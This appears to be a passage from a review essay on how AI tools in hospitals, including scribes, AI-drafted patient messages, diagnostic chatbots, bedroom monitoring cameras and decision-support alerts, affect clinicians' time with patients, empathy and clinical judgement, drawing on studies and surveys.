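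In Singapore, 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. Doctors could exclude patients from the survey, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis. Excluding them was considerate, but a doctor's full attention may matter most to these patients.

### Where the saved time goes

Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes over time among 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe and 6,772 who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation but only 13 minutes less in the electronic record overall. Some of the time saved on notes therefore seems to have gone to other work in the record, perhaps messages or test results. Clinicians with a scribe also had 0.49 more patient visits per week than they would have had without one.

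That extra half visit is relative to colleagues without a scribe. In the unadjusted figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among those without, so the typical clinician with a scribe may have cut back less rather than added visits.

Even half an extra visit a week can use up much or all of the time a scribe saves. Suppose a doctor has two eight-hour clinic days a week and half-hour appointments, and her scribe saves her about 27 minutes a week in the record. Half an extra appointment takes 15 minutes with the patient and nearly as long in the record, which uses up the whole saving. If she has four clinic days, it uses up about half. These schedules are invented, and Rotenstein and colleagues didn't track what clinicians did with their time.

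Saving time doesn't always lead to more appointments. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes per eight scheduled hours, but their visits didn't clearly increase. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39 minutes and saw almost two more patients a week. Women saved about three times as much time on records as men, but both groups added about half a visit.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study at one of the five health systems, found a slightly larger increase of 0.8 visits a week. Physicians with scribes also billed for more work, worth about $3,000 a year per physician. The two studies are not fully independent evidence because the same health system contributed to both.

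Some patients in London may have got more attention in less time when clinicians used AI to take notes. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital, led a study of an AI scribe called TORTUS at nine National Health Service sites. The study reported 23.5% more direct interaction with patients and 8.2% shorter appointments. It covered more than 17,000 patient encounters between June 2024 and February 2025, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. In the emergency department, clinicians saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

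TORTUS, which makes the software, advertises that result to hospitals under the heading *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen*. This is roughly what Sparrow and Hatherley predicted. In St George's' *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients*, health minister Stephen Kinnock praised the scribe as a way to end hospital backlogs and give clinicians more time with patients, but the 47 minutes can't be used in full for both.

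Some savings go to the health system's budget rather than to patients or appointments. Afshar and Baumann report that after the Wisconsin trial, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. The health system plans to use such savings to cover a $2 million budget cut.

Sparrow and Hatherley were right that some of the time saved would go to extra patients, but so far the effect in clinics is small. None of the five health systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, so the effect appeared without the pressure Sparrow and Hatherley described, and their prediction about what managers will do remains largely untested. The most reliable estimates cover only the first five months after clinicians got a scribe, and finance departments may press for more visits when the contract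 comes up for renewal.

The evidence supports Topol's hope more for attention than for time. Clinicians feel more attentive and make a little more eye contact, but no trial has found that scribes lead to longer consultations. Using the saved time for extra appointments still helps the patients who get them. Someone who has waited four hours in an emergency department may care more about being seen than about how long the doctor looks at her. But more short appointments don't provide the deep conversations that Topol has in mind.

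An editorial published with Rotenstein and colleagues' study similarly warns that health systems "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" if they simply convert them into more visits (quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*). The clearest test would be to compare appointment lengths over several years between hospitals that expect clinicians with scribes to take extra bookings and hospitals that protect the time saved.

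### Almost no evidence from the wards

Nearly all of this research comes from outpatient clinics and emergency departments, so it offers little evidence about patients who spend several nights in hospital. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) found no research on AI scribes for inpatients. They interviewed ten first-year doctors in Ireland who had tried one on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds.

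At their hospital, first-year doctors write all the ward-round notes, sometimes hours later because other jobs keep interrupting them. An AI scribe would mainly free up junior doctors' afternoons, and the senior doctor leading the round might spend no more time looking at patients than before. One participant suggested that a single doctor could check and print the notes while the others followed up patients who had been unwell overnight. That would benefit patients, but it is only an expectation, because none of the ten participants had used a scribe on a real ward.

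They also foresaw practical problems. The hospital still uses paper charts, so someone would have to print and file every note. Slow Wi-Fi could hold up the round, and the scribe might not work well from the doorway of an isolation room. In one simulated note, the scribe recorded Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing, as "axial".

Evidence about nurses is thin too, although they spend far more time at the bedside than doctors do. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* describes mixed results from earlier research on nurses who dictate their notes, partly because the software fitted badly with their existing systems. It also mentions a hospital study in which a mobile app for charting at the bedside reduced the time nurses spent on records and gave them more time with patients. Charting at the bedside may help on a ward with or without AI.

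## When software takes over conversations with patients

With an AI scribe, the doctor and patient still talk to each other. Other software writes or speaks to patients in a clinician's place, which is closer to what many interviewees feared. Patients lose much more human contact with some tools than with others. A doctor may still edit an email that software has drafted, but a chatbot can take a medical history without a clinician, and a camera can confirm that a patient is breathing without anyone entering the room.

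There is less research on software that talks with patients than on scribes. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* found 21 relevant studies, but only six were about AI tools in use. The rest covered people's views of AI in general or their responses to invented scenarios.

### Replies that AI drafts and a clinician sends

Most American health systems let patients write to their care team through a secure website. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that these messages surged during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed frequent, so clinicians often answer them outside working hours. Some hospitals now use generative AI to draft the replies. The draft appears in the electronic health record, where the clinician either edits and sends it or writes her own.

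*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In hospitals that tried the drafts with real patients, clinicians seldom used them and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't reliably save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened, much as they do with scribes.

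Letting software draft messages removes very little contact, because the patient would have received a written message anyway. The danger is that a tired doctor skims the draft and sends sympathy she hasn't thought about or advice she hasn't checked. The heavy editing in the early trials suggests that this was not the norm, but better drafts would make skimming more tempting.

### Why readers find AI text kinder

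In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from the online forum Reddit with the answers doctors had given there. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each answer rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, and 4.6% of the doctors'. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of AI and human answers. In 13 of them, readers rated AI as clearly more empathetic; the two exceptions were both about skin conditions. Pooled data from 13 of the 15 studies showed an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in AI's favour. This means a randomly chosen AI answer would have about a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one.

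The studies behind that average had very different results, and 14 of the 15 used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. In the only study with a validated empathy questionnaire, AI scored 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50, and that study used only four patient emails. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) calculated a slightly larger average effect from four studies, but it draws on some of the same research, including the Reddit study, so it adds little independent support.

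AI's lead in empathy ratings is partly due to the length of its answers. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers about plastic surgery scored clearly higher for empathy than clinicians' answers, but its brief answers didn't. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also found that longer answers tend to score higher for compassion.

For Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall's *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), trained assistants analysed the wording of 65 pairs of answers from the Reddit study. The chatbot's answers offered more reassurance and acknowledged feelings more often, but the largest difference was that the doctors' answers seemed more rushed, averaging 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.11 for the chatbot's. The doctors were answering strangers for free, so short answers were to be expected.

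One question came from a 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta and had read that people with the condition live to 35 on average if untreated. The doctor explained why the average might not apply, wrote "YOU are not a statistic" and promised that the writer would not suddenly drop dead. The chatbot called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional. The doctor's answer was blunter but dealt directly with what had frightened the writer.

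None of the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review was the patient who had asked the question. Clinicians were answering their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. The study closest to a hospital setting was a randomised trial at outpatient reception desks in China, where nurses worked either alone or with an AI program that spoke to patients. Raters found the program's answers more empathetic than those of nurses working alone, but they read transcripts, which leave out a nurse's face and tone of voice.

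These experiments are good evidence that AI can write a kinder message than a busy clinician, but they tell us little about care at the bedside, where kindness may mean sitting down, waiting for a painkiller to work or noticing that someone hasn't touched her lunch. A reader who rates one message also can't judge whether its author will remember the patient next week.

### The same words under another name

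Raters in most of these comparisons didn't know that a machine had written some of the answers. Ruben and colleagues tested whether people rate an answer differently depending on who they think wrote it. They showed each of 1,454 online participants a question and an answer, and randomly varied both the real author and the stated author. Participants imagined being the patient and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

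| | Reader believed a doctor wrote it | Reader believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Scores differed by about one point depending on who actually wrote the answer, and by about 0.3 depending on who participants were told had written it. Even when the answers were labelled correctly, the chatbot's scored higher than the doctors' (3.30 against 2.58). However, the researchers excluded about 1,000 other participants, including people who couldn't recall who they were told had written the answers. The results therefore describe attentive readers, and patients who barely notice a label may react to it less.

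Patients of a real health system reacted similarly. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Participants read invented exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Either AI or doctors had written the replies. Regardless of who wrote each reply, the researchers attributed it to a computer or a clinician, or left it unlabelled.

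On a five-point scale, AI's wording raised satisfaction by 0.30 points and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, less than half the gain from AI's wording, and 78% of patients were still satisfied with messages labelled as AI. The label's effect was no worse in the cancer scenario than in the prescription scenario. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may not yet have firm views about which uses of AI are acceptable, or that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

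Other research suggests that the label matters more when a message offers comfort. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people who described emotional situations of their own. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants found the replies labelled as human more supportive and felt better after reading them, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over AI.

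A patient may therefore care much more about who wrote "I'm so sorry" than about who told her to take a tablet with food. This fits with interviews in Northern Ireland, where people said they wanted a person to deliver bad news. But these studies weren't about medical care, and their participants weren't hospital patients.

### Rules on telling patients

Since January 2025, a California law, AB 3030, has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their clinical information. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed.

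The exemption for reviewed messages makes sense if the main danger is an unchecked mistake. But it also covers the drafted replies described above, so a patient in California can receive a warm message and wrongly assume that her doctor chose the words. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between unlabelled messages and those labelled as written by a human, which suggests that people assume a human author unless they learn otherwise.

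Cavalier and colleagues argue for using labels even if labels make patients slightly less satisfied, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and hiding it would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. They also cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who doubts that a bare notice means much to patients and thinks a full technical explanation might overwhelm them.

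There is also a practical argument for disclosure. Rubin and colleagues' participants rated replies labelled as human lower if they suspected AI had helped. If patients learn that unlabelled messages often come from AI, they may start to doubt the ones that doctors write themselves. Requiring a label on every message that involved AI would protect those messages, but California's law can't do this because of its exemption.

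When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five possible notices, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which was the first choice of 33%. That wording is fair if the doctor rewrote the draft, but it overstates her role if she only pressed "send". Richter and colleagues found no study that directly measured long-term trust, so it is unknown how any of these notices affects trust over months or years.

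### Whether simulated empathy is care

Some people object to machine empathy however well it scores, because a program that writes "I'm sorry you're in pain" isn't sorry. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a more practical explanation of why this matters. A person's empathy suggests closeness and future commitment, so it changes what we expect of them. If a nurse sits with a frightened patient for ten minutes at three in the morning, he can reasonably expect her to come if he rings later, because she made time for him despite her other work. A program can produce the same words for everyone with almost no effort, so he can't infer from them that anyone will come.

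On this view, patients who value a message less when they learn that AI wrote it have a sound reason beyond any prejudice, because the message is a weaker promise. But the strength of the promise also depends on whether someone acts on it. If a program's sympathetic messages reliably bring a nurse to the bed, patients can learn to rely on them. A doctor who writes a tender message and never follows it up has also made a poor promise.

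Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, accept that empathic AI has serious pitfalls but think it could improve people's lives. They point out that AI can express empathy without human biases, a point similar to that of the transplant clinician who wanted less emotion in decisions about who gets a liver. The psychologist Desmond Ong, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, stresses that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and that "it's never tired, it's always patient".

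Without software, some patients would get a hurried answer or none. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 Australians and found that 68% would prefer an AI summary of their consultation to no summary, but 88% would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed it first. The participants were younger and better educated than most hospital patients, and a summary is easier to hand over to software than a conversation about dying. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, notes that people still tend to prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

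Much of this disagreement is about what the software replaces. A program is probably worse than an attentive nurse and better than lying awake with nobody to talk to. But hospitals partly control how often patients are left alone like this. A manager who knows that a program will talk to patients at night has less reason to hire another nurse, so the program may end up replacing a person.

### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

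*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript. A doctor watched every chat on a shared screen, ready to stop it if it became unsafe or distressing, but never needed to.

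Patients answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and again after the appointment. Their attitudes were more positive after the chat and stayed that way. They saw AI as more useful and were less concerned about it.

The chatbot may not be the only reason for the favourable results. Before patients filled in the second questionnaire, the supervising doctor talked to them, addressed their concerns and corrected any mistakes. The study also relied on volunteers, offered them $25 to $50 to take part, and had no comparison group. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded it.

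Most patients would happily have used the chatbot again, but fewer than half thought that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Doctors who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy higher than the patients did, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which clinicians judge empathy on patients' behalf.

In interviews, patients often described AMIE as empathetic and less intimidating than a clinical setting. Clinicians said they could build rapport faster and spend more of the visit on advice because patients arrived with their thoughts in order. This was the opposite of what Sparrow and Hatherley had warned about, that software which asks the routine questions could remove an opportunity for care. However, only the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study gave interviews. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians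 said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary, so some of those patients probably had to repeat their story.

The study left out people who might find a chatbot hardest to use or most upsetting. Patients needed a computer, and English had to be their main language. The study also excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. Two participants had to leave when it emerged during the chat that they wanted to discuss one of these excluded topics, not the reason they had given for the appointment. People often raise a difficult subject indirectly, and a clinic that first sends them to a chatbot needs a way to respond when they do.

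AMIE added a conversation to these patients' care, and nearly all of them still saw a clinician as planned. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a clinic used the chatbot to shorten or replace appointments.

### Explaining results and sending patients home

Software that explains test results could shorten appointments more directly. Richter and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in plain language. Patients' understanding rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. A patient who already understands her report may be glad to leave early, but she may also lose the time she needed to work up the courage to ask whether the cancer will kill her.

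Hospitals can also hand discharge conversations to software. Before a patient goes home, someone has to explain her medicines, the warning signs to watch for and whom to call. In Wells and Park's fictional night shift, the "AI nurse" does this badly. Hippocratic AI makes programs that talk to patients. Brodeur and colleagues report that the company limits these programs to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and has them hand over to human nurses when necessary.

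There is little evidence on how patients fare when a program handles their discharge. Much of the conversation is routine, and a program could repeat the instructions as often as a patient liked. It is harder to detect that a patient has nodded throughout without understanding which tablets to stop, or that he has nobody at home to help him wash. The program can hand such patients over to a nurse only if it detects these problems.

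### Cameras in place of bedside checks

A camera can remove the conversation with the patient entirely. Oxevision, also called LIO, is a system for psychiatric wards made by the British company LIO, formerly Oxehealth. An infrared camera in the patient's bedroom tracks movement and measures pulse and breathing, and staff see the information on a tablet or a screen at the nurses' station. *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms* (Weaver, 2026) reported that about 40% of NHS mental health trusts use the system and that the UK's information commissioner was investigating it over privacy.

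The older method also offers little relational care. In high-secure hospitals, staff usually look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, a 2023 study. Staff can miss a decline between checks, and the checks themselves can cause insomnia, which other research links to agitation and suicidal behaviour. But a nurse who comes to the door may see that the patient is crying and go in.

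Supporters think the camera can add to these checks and could also let patients sleep. TEWV's *LIO Procedure* (2024), the policy of a mental health trust in northern England, allows staff to disturb patients less at night if the clinical team agrees and the care plan gives the details. It also states that LIO doesn't replace any part of the trust's usual observation procedure. According to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, the maker argues that its system has helped staff respond to safety incidents.

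Patients disagree about Oxevision. In *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) defend their 2023 study at Broadmoor, a high-secure hospital, and write that staff and patients there mostly found the system acceptable. But some patients felt that it violated their dignity or were embarrassed that staff could watch them, and it had failed to detect one patient's deterioration before their death.

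Others object much more strongly. In *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*, Woodward reports that a former patient in Essex said the "frightening" cameras had made her more unwell. The health ombudsman partly upheld her complaint. NSUN, a patient-led mental health network, demands in its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* that each patient give specific and continuing consent and that hospitals not use the cameras to make up for staff shortages. NSUN also reports that in October 2025 the maker acknowledged for the first time that recording bedrooms around the clock could be "a significant invasion of privacy".

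The most serious allegation is that staff have watched the screen when they should have gone to the patient's room. Campaigners told the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, that this had led to some deaths, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families urged the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. A policy like TEWV's forbids staff to use the camera in place of a visit, but when a ward is short-staffed at night, they may be tempted to check the screen instead of walking to the bedroom.

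NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, is unusually direct about the fear of lost contact. It says hospitals should not use technology specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients, or as a "solution" to low staffing. They should seek consent from every patient able to give it, and never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. If a tool is supposed to free up time, they should check whether it does and whether staff then spend that time with patients. Most research on AI scribes has not answered the second question.

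The guidance also quotes a review NHS England requested, which concluded that current evidence "does not support the use of surveillance technologies" to improve safety or care quality, or to reduce costs. In its response to the principles, NSUN criticises them for asking trusts to behave ethically without obliging them to. England's care regulator, the CQC, takes a similar position to NHS England on staffing. In *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, it tells its inspectors that hospitals shouldn't use these systems to cut staff numbers.

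Dewa and colleagues have suggested a pilot study comparing patients' safety under Oxevision with and without physical checks. It could show whether the camera is a safe substitute for a look through the door. To learn what else patients lose, the researchers would also have to count how often a routine check turns into a conversation.

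## What happens to clinical judgement

Decision-support software usually leaves clinicians at the bedside, but it may change how they think. AI now matches or beats doctors at many diagnostic tasks, so clinicians can't defend their judgement just by claiming to be more accurate. They fear that staff will stop thinking for themselves when software offers an answer, and that even a correct diagnosis won't make up for what patients lose as a result. In experiments, wrong advice from software easily misleads clinicians. The evidence that they lose skills is weaker, and in breast screening AI has helped radiologists find more cancers.

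### What a diagnosis leaves out

In a commentary covered by UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two American doctors, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, consider what is left for clinicians. They accept that AI can equal or outdo doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records. But they argue that deciding what to do about the illness has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks this patient should accept.

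That choice depends partly on context. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, and many patients have other illnesses or circumstances that a trial didn't cover. The 78-year-old woman with pneumonia also has cancer, so a treatment that works well for most people with pneumonia may suit her badly. Parsons and Rodman think departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine.

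The patient's account and values matter too. She might accept a slightly higher risk of relapse to get home before her sister's visit ends. Software could take this preference into account if someone recorded it or a chatbot asked her about it.

Parsons and Rodman therefore base their argument mainly on responsibility. A doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that this responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision.

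Their argument is convincing for decisions about how to live with an illness, but less so for reading a scan, where most patients would probably prefer the more accurate reader. Having something to lose can also distort judgement, since a doctor who fears blame may order tests that her patient doesn't need.

### Patients as streams of data

The fear that staff will come to see patients as data is especially strong for "computer perception". In this approach, phones and wearable devices record things like movement, location, typing, voice and heart rate, and algorithms use the recordings to infer someone's mood or predict a relapse.

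*Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 102 people, conducted between January and August 2023. The interviewees were 20 adolescents (many with a condition such as autism or anxiety), 20 of their caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy. Their concerns included privacy, bias and the reduction of people to measurements. Many of the concerns were fundamentally about whether an algorithm could identify what a signal meant to the person who produced it.

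One adolescent always works through a to-do list, even on bad days, so a system might not notice the stress. Another worried that a five-minute bad mood would be read as possible depression. A caregiver pointed out that some anxious people fidget and sweat, while others look uninterested. Patients and caregivers raised the problem of context more than the other groups did, so this fear doesn't come only from professionals protecting their role.

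A scholar in the study objected that psychiatry has no equivalent of the biopsy, which can show whether AI read a mammogram correctly. Developers have to train psychiatric algorithms on questionnaires and diagnoses that are themselves uncertain, so a precise-looking score may be no more reliable than those sources.

Even accurate data can leave out what matters. A correct sleep average, for example, doesn't show that someone is awake at night because her husband is dying. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 health professionals reviewed a year of invented data on activity, sleep and blood pressure for people at risk of heart disease. They liked the quick overview the AI summaries gave, and the summaries' averages were off by only about 4%. But they wanted summaries better tailored to the individual, and worried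 about relying on them too much.

Clinicians could also use the same data to start a conversation. A psychiatrist who sees that a patient has hardly slept for four nights can ask about it before the next appointment. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues suggest that clinicians and patients agree in advance what to monitor, when to act on it, and what to do if the data and the patient's account conflict. That would protect the patient's say, but the interviews were about potential uses, and no interviewee had tested such a plan.

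### One alert, step by step

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In an invented case, a woman with pneumonia triggers an alert for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on her second night in hospital. Her nurse saw her 20 minutes earlier and thought she looked well. Automation bias could affect how staff respond to the alert.

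1. The nurse goes back to the bedside with sepsis already in mind. The patient's pulse is fast. Without the alert, the nurse would have put this down to a walk to the toilet, but now it looks like a symptom. Automation bias can start here, by changing what she notices.
2. She talks to the patient, who says that a coughing fit frightened her but she feels no worse than at supper. Her skin is warm and she is making sense. None of this is in the record yet, so the algorithm couldn't have used it.
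3. The nurse decides whether to call the doctor. If she ignores the alert and is wrong, she will have to explain why. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, warns that agreeing with the AI may feel less risky than defending a decision to overrule it. She may therefore follow an alert that she doesn't believe.
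4. The doctor, who is covering several wards, hears about it by phone. If the nurse opens with the alert, he may order antibiotics before she gets to how the patient looks.
5. He asks what she thinks. They agree on a blood test now and another check in an hour, and the nurse explains the needle to the patient. The doctor records his reasons, and he will have to answer for the decision if it turns out badly.

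Here the alert prompted a sensible check, and the decision still drew on the nurse's impression. With less time, the doctor could easily have skipped the question in the last step.

How much weight an alert deserves depends on how often such alerts are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2021 evaluation of a sepsis model that Epic had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

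Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms. An alert raised the chance of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and having no alert lowered it only to about 5%. An experienced nurse's impression could reasonably outweigh either result. Newer models may be much better, but a nurse who sees alerts one at a time can't work out how accurate her hospital's model is.

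### How easily wrong advice misleads

In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

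Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The experiment exaggerates the everyday danger, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and the readings affected no patients.

Software can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. On a ward, a nurse might similarly worry less about a patient who looks grey and quiet if the screen shows no alert.

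Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained deliberate errors. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Doctors also get bad advice from people. In one experiment, they did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. A junior doctor who defers to a mistaken consultant makes the same kind of error. But a faulty program can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, while a consultant's blind spot affects only her own patients.

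### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of the doctors who answered the question were at least mildly concerned about deskilling. More of them were somewhat or very concerned about students and trainee doctors (70%) than about colleagues (40%) or themselves (28%).

People often think that others are more easily led than they are, which could explain part of this gap. But there is also good reason to worry about trainees, who may never learn to do without AI what older doctors have done for decades. Doctors in their first ten years of practice were more worried about their own skills (35%) than those with over 30 years' experience (21%).

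The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen but was used only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards.

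The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*, the specialist Omer Ahmad called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, another professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests busier or more tired doctors may have found less. He doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, but thinks a change of habits is possible.

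The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for how rushed the doctors were. Detection with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern could reflect a general decline at the centres or a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination didn't change.

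The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

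| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

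Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention, and "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The harm to a patient whose adenoma was missed would be the same, but attention is presumably easier to restore than a lost skill.

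Neither study shows what happens to students who train with AI from the start, the group that doctors worry about most. Even the least experienced Norwegian participants had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

### Better decisions that people still make

The best reply to these fears is that AI can improve decisions while people still make them. A Swedish breast screening trial, whose final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, Sánchez reports. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared.

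A higher detection rate could just mean finding more harmless cancers, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for a cancer that would never have caused them problems.

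For women in screening, this is strong evidence that automation bias doesn't cancel out the benefits of AI. It is weaker evidence about the kind of judgement that Parsons and Rodman describe, because reading a mammogram is a narrow task, the radiologist can look again at any suspicious spot, and the radiologist usually doesn't meet the woman. The trial also didn't test how well the radiologists would read without AI after getting used to it.

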